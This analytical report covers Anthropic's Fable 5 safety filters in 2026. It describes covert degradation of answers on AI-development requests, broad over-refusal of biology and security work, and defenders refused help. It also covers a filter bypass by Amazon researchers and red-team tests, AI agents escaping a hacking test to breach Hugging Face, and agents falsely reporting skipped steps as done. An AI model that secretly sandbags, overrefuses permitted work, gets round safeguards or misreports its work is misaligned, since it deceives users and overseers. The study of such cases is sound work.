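The classifier for AI development originally worked differently from the others. When it detected a request about building the most advanced language models, such as one about training infrastructure, Fable 5 still replied but gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage of the system card, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

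Anthropic said it worried that the model could speed up other companies whose systems would pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic argued that a technical restriction would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. It admitted it was unsure how severe the risk was, and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

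Many researchers objected within hours, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman reports that critics thought the policy broke a basic expectation that a tool either does what a user asks or notifies the user that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy appalling. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for others, which would increase the imbalance of power. According to Understanding AI, critics also feared that academics would not be able to reliably measure the model's abilities.

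Anthropic had reversed the decision by the end of June 10. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and software developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this whole category of refusals.

Secrecy is useful against an adaptive attacker, because someone who gets a poor answer and no warning can't easily tell whether the filter caught the request or the model did badly. But a harmless user can't easily tell either, and may rely on the answer. Users also can't report wrongful blocks they can't see, so the developer loses one of its main ways of finding and correcting them.

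The 0.03% figure was a poor measure of the harm for the same reason. On a service with 10 million requests a day, the restriction would affect about 3,000 of them, but anyone doing AI research who got a disappointing answer would have to wonder whether the restriction had affected it. Making the fallback visible removed that doubt, even if the filter kept flagging the same requests.

### Blocking almost all biology

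The biology filter on Fable 5 was much broader than the weapons filters on Anthropic's earlier models, partly because the company now assumed a stronger attacker.

Its system card distinguishes two levels of danger. At the first, a model might help people with basic technical training make known weapons. At the second, it might substitute for rare experts and so help a well-resourced team develop new ones. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the second level, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of success.

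Part of the evidence was an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams with one. Six teams are too few to be conclusive, but the result would be surprising if plant disease specialists had kept a large advantage.

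A filter's task is harder if its designers assume a stronger attacker. A novice who wants to make a known weapon has to ask about a fairly recognisable set of subjects. An expert team may mostly want help with steps that also occur in ordinary research, and Anthropic says sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous work as legitimate research. Some legitimate work also involves dangerous material. For example, researchers grow the viruses that live vaccines protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A filter meant to stop an expert team therefore has to block many legitimate researchers too, unless it has information about who is asking.

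Even a very broad filter might not stop the strongest attackers. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected biology capabilities if it made a determined effort, for instance by stealing the model. Anthropic didn't think states were prioritizing such attempts. Blocking more biology questions does nothing to prevent theft, so a broader filter mainly restricts capable attackers who use the public service.

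At launch the filter blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic announced a replacement 59 days later, on August 7. To build it, the company rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, collected comments from internal and external experts, produced new training examples, and retrained the classifier.

In Anthropic's testing across its products, the new filter reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company expected far fewer interruptions when people asked about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and said that healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. The change most helped people whose questions had been the easiest to recognise as harmless. Requests that Anthropic considers dual use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and the company acknowledged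 that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### Did the new biology filter miss more?

If the launch filter produced 1,000 fallbacks, the new one would produce about 150 on the same requests. If the new filter still catches everything Anthropic wants it to catch, at most about 150 of the original 1,000 blocks were of harmful or dual-use requests, and at least about 850 were of requests the company now considers acceptable. If the new filter misses some harmful or dual-use requests that the launch filter caught, the number of wrongful blocks at launch could be lower.

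We can't tell from the 85% figure which of these is true. Suppose two of the original 1,000 requests came from someone planning harm. Fallbacks would drop by about 85% whether the new filter stopped both or neither. Serious misuse is so rare that even a large rise in misses would hardly change the total number of fallbacks.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement doesn't report how often the old or new classifier misses such content. The new classifier may be more accurate overall, or it may block fewer harmless requests only by missing more harmful ones. Finding out would require results from both classifiers on the same set of harmful requests.

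FAR.AI's tests ended in July, before the filter was rewritten, so they don't measure how well the replacement works. Fable 5's perfect score on plainly worded biology questions came from the very broad launch filter.

A separate monitoring system provides some evidence about misses in general. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude has since June assessed its own conversations immediately after each response and flagged suspicious ones for later review. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

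These figures compare one detector with another, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed. The 1% rate also produces many false flags. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the system catches 78% of those, it flags about 128 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A false flag here mainly takes up reviewers' time, though the same ratio would be intolerable in a filter that blocks people. The reported figures don't include an estimate of how much harmful biology gets past the new filter, but reviewing such flags could give Anthropic one.

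### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. The model's *System Card* (2026) says that anyone may now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable text that programmers write. The filter still blocks searches in compiled programs, which consist of machine instructions.

The reasoning is that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, whereas attackers often have only the finished program. The new rule is more practical than the earlier one because a classifier can recognise a file's type much more easily than it can judge how obscure a vulnerability is. It is still a rough guide to intent, since attackers can download open-source code, and a hospital checking a supplier's device may have only the compiled version of its software. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for examining compiled programs.

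Because the new model was more capable at cyber tasks, the company kept a wide safety margin. It reports that Fable 5.1's filter wrongly blocks fewer sessions than Fable 5's did at launch but more than Opus 5's. To check this, it sampled cyber-related traffic from earlier models, used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of them each filter would block. This measures the burden on security staff better than an average over all sessions would, because it counts only work like theirs. But its accuracy depends on the language model's judgment of what is defensive, and users of earlier models may have made simpler requests.

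For cybersecurity, Anthropic also published evidence about misses. The filter caught everything in its test set of harmful requests, and an automated attacker had about as much success against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Three outside groups tested the safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. Four of its sessions ended with a working exploit, each time with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps.
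- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that it could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 100 dual-use queries and none of 100 harmful ones.

Together with the fall in wrongful blocks, these results suggest the classifier improved. But a test that a filter passes perfectly can't show whether the filter has become slightly better or worse. Seventy-four hours is also short compared with the roughly 3,700 hours participants in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge needed to produce one universal jailbreak.

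The rule change also complicates the comparison. Once Anthropic allows vulnerability searches in source code, letting one through no longer counts as a miss, and blocking one counts as a wrongful block. Anthropic dismissed one of Trajectory Labs' 11 reported breaks because its policy permits finding and patching a vulnerability. That may well be the right policy, but some of the improvement comes from a new definition of error.

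Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, and the outside tests described above were of cyber tasks, so those tests can't be used to answer the question about the August rewrite.

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that it produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in the company's early tests. The 55% figure can't be combined with the 85% figure, which covered biology alone and compared different filters. Le Goff also describes an independent evaluation in which a request for a plan to make an application more secure still triggered a switch to another model, although Anthropic lists strengthening a system's defences as a benign use.

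Blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic has released newer Opus models. As Fable improves and the fallback stays the same, blocked users get answers that fall further short of what Fable would have given them. A 55% fall in blocks may therefore reduce the total disruption to security staff by less than 55%.

### Who should judge the margin?

Anthropic's main defence is that it can narrow a broad filter later, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary published on the forum LessWrong, adds that users were never going to get the model without safeguards. On this view, without the safeguards users would have had Opus in every session, instead of falling back to it in 5% of them.

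The argument is convincing as a comparison between an early launch and a delay. The biology filter took about two months to fix, which fits Anthropic's estimate of weeks or months. If the company had waited, everyone would have had to use Opus until August. Biologists did much the same anyway, but the early launch gave most people a better model during that time, apart from the weeks of suspension.

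However, the comparison assumes that the filter had to be imprecise. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards only in the month before launch, and starting earlier might have produced a better filter by June. The defence also weakens with time. Fable 5.1 still didn't serve professional biologists in September, and narrowing the filter later won't recover the research they could have done with the model in the meantime.

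The risk of catastrophe could justify a margin of any width, just as the worst-case rule could, unless someone also estimates uplift, or how much an answer would add to a person's ability to make a weapon. Explaining what protein is adds nothing, so the size of the possible disaster is no reason in itself to block that question. Blocking it made sense only because the filter could not yet distinguish it from dangerous questions.

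The main objection is that Anthropic decided how broad the filters would be, while its users bore the consequences. The company also had its own reasons to launch early. Goldman notes that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before. It had an even more direct interest in the restriction on AI development, because the people it was blocking included competitors.

Those interests can also favor blocking less. Customers notice wrongful blocks, complain and can move to another company. The model was answering "What is protein?" again within days. When the filter misses a harmful request, nobody complains, and the developer may never learn of it. Once a model is on sale, users therefore mostly push for a narrower filter, whether or not the classifier has become good enough to allow one.

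Outsiders therefore have more reason to demand evidence when a developer narrows a filter than when it launches with a broad one. For the August rewrite, Anthropic could let an outside group test the old and new biology filters on the same confidential set of harmful and dual-use requests, add attacks designed against the new filter, and publish both filters' miss rates.

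## The US suspension of Claude Fable 5 over one bypass

Many users found Claude Fable 5's filters too broad, but three days after the model went on sale, the US government concluded that the filters were too weak. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the cyber filter. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone. It returned on July 1 with a new filter that stops the reported technique but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

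The government published neither the order nor the results of its own tests. The public record consists of Anthropic's statements, a few posts by officials, letters that reporters obtained, and unnamed sources who contradict one another.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass in a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the cyber abilities of every company's leading models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

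| Date (2026) | Event | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass | Sources familiar with Amazon |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 down | A source at Anthropic |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The export-control order arrives | Anthropic; press reports give a similar time |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Press reports |
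| June 26 | Commerce lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again | Commerce's letter |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce and Anthropic |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | Anthropic |

The two sides disagree about what happened before the order arrived, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a public post by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the bypass no serious risk and refused to fix it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company says Anthropic never refused and that the first call consisted of a request to take Fable 5 down, without details.

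The order itself required only a license before any foreign national could use the two models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, and some of its own employees are foreign, so it shut both models down completely. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) quotes a US official as saying that Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick when he realized the order would have this effect, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

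Lutnick named an unusually strong attacker in his letter. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter.

The bypass may not have been the only motive. One unnamed source told Albergotti that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, although Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. The order also covered Mythos 5, which vetted partners already used with fewer safeguards, and a bypass of Fable 5's filter doesn't explain that.

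Partners who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access to it for at least two weeks. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order vacated. The customer argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department's earlier guidance did not treat remote access to software as an export.

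### How far did the bypass reach?

Amazon's report is not public. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read it at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused at first. In her view, the filter eventually let through ordinary defensive work that any useful model must be able to do. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, though Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report.

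Anthropic says the technique led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The company then tried the same work on weaker models, and it is the only source for the results. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic names in the exploit test, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

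According to Fox Business, officials believed the problem was much worse and that the workaround unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. The US official who spoke to Axios said the government had run its own tests, but nobody has released them.

Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws described in Amazon's report. If GPT-5.5 can find them too, Fable 5's answers about them gave an attacker no uplift. But those flaws were already known or planted by the researchers, and many models could find them, so finding them doesn't show whether the same technique would have led Fable 5 to flaws that no other model can find. Testing that would require using the technique on much harder targets and comparing the results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement includes no such test.

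### The case for acting first

A demonstration shows only the minimum that a bypass can do. On June 12, officials knew that one technique worked on some flaws, and they couldn't know within hours whether it worked on others. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and the public had access to the same underlying model behind a filter. Anthropic said that the hole in the filter was small, but it also stood to lose money if the model came down.

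Delay could also do permanent damage, whereas a suspended model can go back on sale. If an attacker uses the model to find a serious flaw in widely used software, the attacker will still know about the flaw after the model is switched off the next day.

We can write this argument as a rule. Let s be the probability that the bypass opens abilities other models lack, D the expected damage from each further day online if it does, and C the cost of each day offline. Suspension is worthwhile as long as

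s × D > C.

Suppose a day offline costs $50 million and a day with a wide-open bypass costs $1 billion in expected damage (both numbers are invented). The government should suspend the model if s is above 5%. If officials think s is 20% on the first afternoon, each day offline costs $50 million and prevents $200 million in expected damage. If tests later lower their estimate to 1%, each further day still costs $50 million but prevents only $10 million. An order that was right on June 12 could therefore have been wrong by June 20, so the reasons for keeping it in force matter as much as the reasons for issuing it.

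The rule also depends on what officials should have believed before Amazon called. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also said at launch that it expected narrow bypasses.

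If that warning was right, one bypass report was hardly news. Suppose officials had put s at 2% before the report. Suppose also that a filter with only narrow holes has a 90% chance of producing such a report in its first days, and a filter with a wide hole has a 99% chance. Bayes' rule then gives

s = (0.02 × 0.99) / (0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 2.2%.

The report barely changes the estimate, and 2.2% is below the 5% threshold. But if a filter with only narrow holes would produce such a report just 20% of the time, the same calculation gives about 9%, which would justify suspension. Much of the dispute depends on how surprising the bypass was. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of its trends report, so a narrow one in a new model should not have surprised anyone who followed the field.

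Officials were also concerned about how Anthropic reacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had tried to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it. If the company did dismiss the report, officials could reasonably have worried about how it would handle the next one. But a poor reaction on the phone is not evidence of what the technique can get the model to do, and the company denies having reacted that way.

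Even if officials were right to act, a less disruptive measure might have been enough. Sending every request that involved code to Opus 4.8 for a few days would probably have blocked the bypass while keeping Fable 5 available for other requests. A 90-minute deadline left little time to arrange this. Export law was also a poor fit, because it let officials restrict users by nationality when the problem was with one kind of request.

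### Zero tolerance for bypasses

Anthropic objected that recalling models over a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the standard were applied to everyone. If 1,000 people probe a new model in its first week and each has a 0.5% chance of finding some narrow bypass, the chance that nobody finds one is 0.995^1000, or less than 1%. At that rate, a regulator who recalled every model with a known bypass would recall nearly all of them.

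It is less clear that the government applied this standard. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass, which no developer is known to be able to build. But an administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar that Mythos had set. This is a coherent reply to the complaint that weaker models could do the same things, because a bypass matters more when the model is more dangerous, even if the first outputs it allows are harmless.

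The government accepted an imperfect safeguard, lifting the controls in exchange for a filter that blocks one technique in most cases. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two months later. Anthropic's prediction was about a rule that officials may have wanted in June but did not enforce afterwards.

Zero tolerance would also discourage people from looking for bypasses. A developer that may lose its product over any bypass testers find has a reason to invite fewer testers and keep their reports private. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic instead opened a program for outside researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks.

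### The new filter

Anthropic says the retrained classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report over 99% of the time, and that what still gets through is too vague to help an attacker. The company gave no figure for the increase in wrongly blocked coding and debugging requests.

Fixing one visible failure in this way can make a filter worse overall. The hypothetical service described earlier receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter stops 95 of those and wrongly blocks about 50,000 harmless requests. If two of the five misses use a newly reported technique, retraining might stop both but also block another 0.1% of harmless requests, or about 10,000 a day.

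| Filter (illustrative) | Misses per day | Wrongful blocks per day | Reported technique blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 5 | 50,000 | 0% |
| After the fix | 3 | 60,000 | 100% |

The fix wrongly blocks 5,000 requests for each additional malicious request it stops, nearly ten times the filter's earlier average of 526. If stopping one malicious request justifies at most 1,000 wrongful blocks, the fix does more harm than good, although anyone who tests only the reported technique will see a complete success.

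A developer could avoid the extra wrongful blocks by loosening the filter elsewhere, but it would miss more there, and the gap would go unnoticed until someone found it. Anthropic evidently accepted more wrongful blocks instead.

Whether the new classifier was worthwhile also depends on how far the technique reached, which is still unknown. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. If the technique reached no further than that, the classifier barely hinders attackers, and blocking more coding requests has almost no benefit. If officials were right that it reached much further, the classifier may have been justified despite the additional blocked requests. Anthropic's position in the dispute therefore implies that its own fix did more harm than good, apart from getting the model back.

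The fix is also poorly suited to the attacker in Lutnick's letter. A foreign intelligence service can hire experts who adapt their methods, and a 99% success rate against one known technique is weak evidence that the fix will stop the next one they try. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to remove the behavior would weaken the model for defenders. The increase in blocked debugging requests is consistent with that, but the size of the effect is unknown without a figure for the increase.

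The public learned the government's opinion of the filter mostly second-hand. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have one weakness that officials want fixed. But if CAISI also thought highly of the original filter, the case for taking the model down is weaker.

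### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no agreed way to rate the bypass's severity. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that because nobody can fully solve the problem of jailbreaks, organizations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to deal with first.

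The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

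The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example when a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or when no fix is possible soon, but they may not lower it. This rule makes sense for a scale that developers apply to their own products, because it stops a company from arguing down a score it dislikes.

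The rule also pushes scores upward. Suppose 100 jailbreaks belong at level 2, but the calculation puts 25 at level 1, 50 at level 2 and 25 at level 3. Reviewers spot every mistake but can only raise scores, so 75 end up at level 2 and 25 at level 3. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, the group looks twice as serious as it is (75 + 25 × 5 = 200, not 100). A developer that matched its response to those scores would overreact and probably block more legitimate work than necessary.

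### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic applies the scale to its Log4Shell example. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model could find it, scores high on capability, so the other three axes count toward its level.

A jailbreak has zero capability gain and is rated CJS-0 if someone can get exactly the same output from a current model, because scanners already detect the flaw. The rating stays the same even if the technique is widely available online and works on the first try, which would earn the highest scores for discoverability and ease of weaponization.

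In the blocking rule, H, the harm that a block prevents, has fallen to almost nothing, while B, the damage a wrongful block does, is unchanged. A block that was worthwhile in 2021 would now only hinder people checking old systems. Developers should rescore jailbreaks as public tools improve, and loosen filters that no longer serve a purpose. The rule against lowering a score can't sensibly apply across years, because Log4Shell would then keep its 2021 level forever.

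A moving baseline also has a drawback, because it can hide a rise in total danger. If several companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing beyond what the others already allow, and every score drops to zero.

### Would the scale have settled the dispute?

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score zero for capability gain, making it CJS-0. An official who believed that the technique gave access to Mythos's full abilities would score it four, the maximum, on the same axis. The scale would have been useful for identifying exactly where Anthropic and the official disagreed, but not for determining who was right.

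Capability gain is also the axis that takes longest to judge. On the evening of the order, Anthropic could already say that GPT-5.5 had found the same flaws, because checking whether another model can find known flaws takes hours. Establishing that a technique can't produce anything worse takes much longer and may never be conclusive. Because a single score doesn't separate these two questions, it would be better to report one level for what a jailbreak has demonstrably done and another for what it might plausibly do, with a date by which testing should narrow the gap.

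The developer also has a stake in the result. A scale that gives a score of zero when other models can do the same supports the argument Anthropic was making in June. Measuring uplift is sound, since uplift is what matters to an attacker's victims, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the comparison models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also build or host AI models, so their involvement doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An outside body such as CAISI could score capability gain instead.

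The scale doesn't measure wrongful blocks. For a CJS-2 jailbreak, it wouldn't distinguish a fix that blocked a thousand more harmless requests a day from one that blocked a million more. A count of added wrongful blocks was needed for the June fix because the people it harmed were programmers who had no part in the negotiations. A developer could publish that count next to the severity of the jailbreak that prompted the fix.

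A score also doesn't determine what a government should do. Anthropic promises to begin deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but its draft includes no threshold for taking a model off the market. On June 18, four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard. They requested answers by June 26 (Members of Congress, 2026), but no reply appears to be public.

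In a letter of June 30, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic committed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases and report malicious activity, but he reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no hearing or appeal. Anthropic therefore has a strong incentive to keep its filters broad, since it knows that it can lose the product over a bypass but doesn't know how serious the bypass would have to be.

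The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating system uses the same four measures, so the idea has spread beyond one company, although Anthropic helped found the forum. No government appears to have adopted either draft.

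## Security staff and health researchers refused help, and verified access as a remedy

Two weeks after Fable 5 came back with a stricter cyber filter, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported that AI safeguards had hindered its response to a security breach. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems, and its staff needed to find out quickly what the agents had done.

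### Hugging Face's blocked log analysis

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by intruders. They wanted to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

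The disclosure doesn't name the models that refused. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*, which summarizes a post-mortem by the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, describes them only as leading Western closed models. That description fits several companies' products, so we can't tell from it whether Fable 5's new filter was involved.

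In its disclosure, Hugging Face also doesn't state how much time it lost to the refusals. Using AI instead of working by hand saved days, and Hugging Face kept most of that saving by switching models. A team with no substitute model would have lost those days, and might have spent them unsure which credentials the intruders had. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and could have read the log by hand, only more slowly, so Help Net Security overstates the case when it concludes that effective defense would have been impossible without the switch.

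Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. Running the model in-house avoids refusals and keeps the attacker's data and any stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models and was sharing its experience with the providers.

A filter that reads only the request would struggle with such a log, because an attacker could paste in the same commands and ask for the next step. The answers would differ, though, since a timeline of what somebody did last weekend is little use for breaking into anything. Exchange classifiers, which score an answer together with its request, could in principle allow the timeline and block the next step, so they may prevent some wrongful blocks of this kind.

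### What 2,390 student requests show

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, examines how often models refuse to help defenders. It uses 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The paper covers three models from 2024 and doesn't give the year of the competition.

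| Group of requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Software labelled an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. Some phrases were plain refusals, such as "I can't help". Others were warnings that something was potentially malicious or could be used for harm, and a helpful answer about malware might well include one. The labelling may therefore partly explain the high refusal rates for malware analysis and system hardening.

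To check the software, three of the researchers read 200 answers. The software had labelled 100 of them as refusals, but the researchers counted only 70, and they agreed with the software on 160 answers. These figures imply that 35 of the 100 labelled refusals were wrong and that the software missed five real refusals among the other 100 answers. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow for the overall rate, because labelled refusals made up half of the sample and only about 12% of the full set. If the same error rates held for all 2,390 answers, about 102 of the 291 labelled refusals would be wrong and about 105 real ones would be missing, so the errors would nearly cancel out. The overall rate of 12.2% may therefore be about right, though the rates for single tasks could be quite inaccurate.

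The zero for log analysis is weak evidence about work like Hugging Face's, even though it seems to contradict their experience. The software sorted each request into the first matching category on a list, and log analysis came last, so a student who asked for signs of a breach in a log would have been counted under incident response. Most of the requests left under log analysis didn't mention attacks.

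Requests containing one of eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 2.72 times as often as the rest (30.5% against 11.2%). The paper calls the other requests semantically equivalent, but the figure doesn't come from matched pairs, so some of the difference may reflect harder or riskier tasks. The published rates also imply that only about 118 requests contained any of the words, and that about 88% of refused requests contained none. When the researchers trained software to predict refusals, it did much better using the general meaning of a request (a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) than using the listed words and claims of authorization (0.57). Teaching defenders to avoid certain words would therefore not solve the problem.

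Telling the model that the work was authorized didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned a competition, a defending team or something similar, and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed these statements and kept the task the same, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. That is about ten fewer refusals, and some could have disappeared by chance if the researchers retried only requests that had been refused. Models refused 50% of requests that had both an attack word and a claim of authorization, but there were only about ten such requests.

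Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learn to distrust claims of authorization because attackers make them too. That distrust would be reasonable up to a point. Anyone can type "I'm authorized", so the claim is weak evidence that a request is harmless, but it is hardly evidence of bad intent. In one of the paper's examples, a student asked for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network. The student was a legitimate competitor, but a model has no way to verify whose network it is.

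All three models are two years old, so the study doesn't show how often current models refuse defenders. Newer models often also have external filters that block requests independently of the model. The paper's warning about agents has become more relevant since then. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an AI agent cleaning up after an intrusion may skip the refused step and report the job as finished.

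### Claude and the hantavirus outbreak

There is much less evidence about health researchers. Digital Trends and The Next Web report that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Both articles draw on the same *Wall Street Journal* investigation, so they count as one source. Neither gives the date, the version of Claude, the questions asked or the length of any delay.

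The outbreak was probably the one on the cruise ship MV Hondius, which Stobbe (2026) covered in May in *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*. If so, the refusals happened before Fable 5 went on sale and came from an earlier model's safeguards. *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a forum post from the same month by the anonymous user pell, gives this a little support. Pell reported asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine, after which a filter paused the chat and gave the option to continue it with an older model.

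An outbreak makes a fixed filter less accurate when its mistakes do the most harm. Suppose a model normally gets 1,000 questions a day about a virus, ten of them from people who mean harm. If an outbreak raises the total to 100,000 and the number of malicious questions stays at ten, the chance that a given question is malicious falls from 1% to 0.01%. Each wrongful block may also delay work on a treatment. Both changes are reasons to block less. A developer could loosen the filter for that pathogen until the outbreak ends, although a patient attacker could wait for the looser filter.

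August's rewritten biology filter wouldn't have solved the problem for specialists, because Anthropic kept blocking professional biology questions on its Fable models. By contrast, OpenAI executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers, according to Digital Trends.

### Where blocked users go

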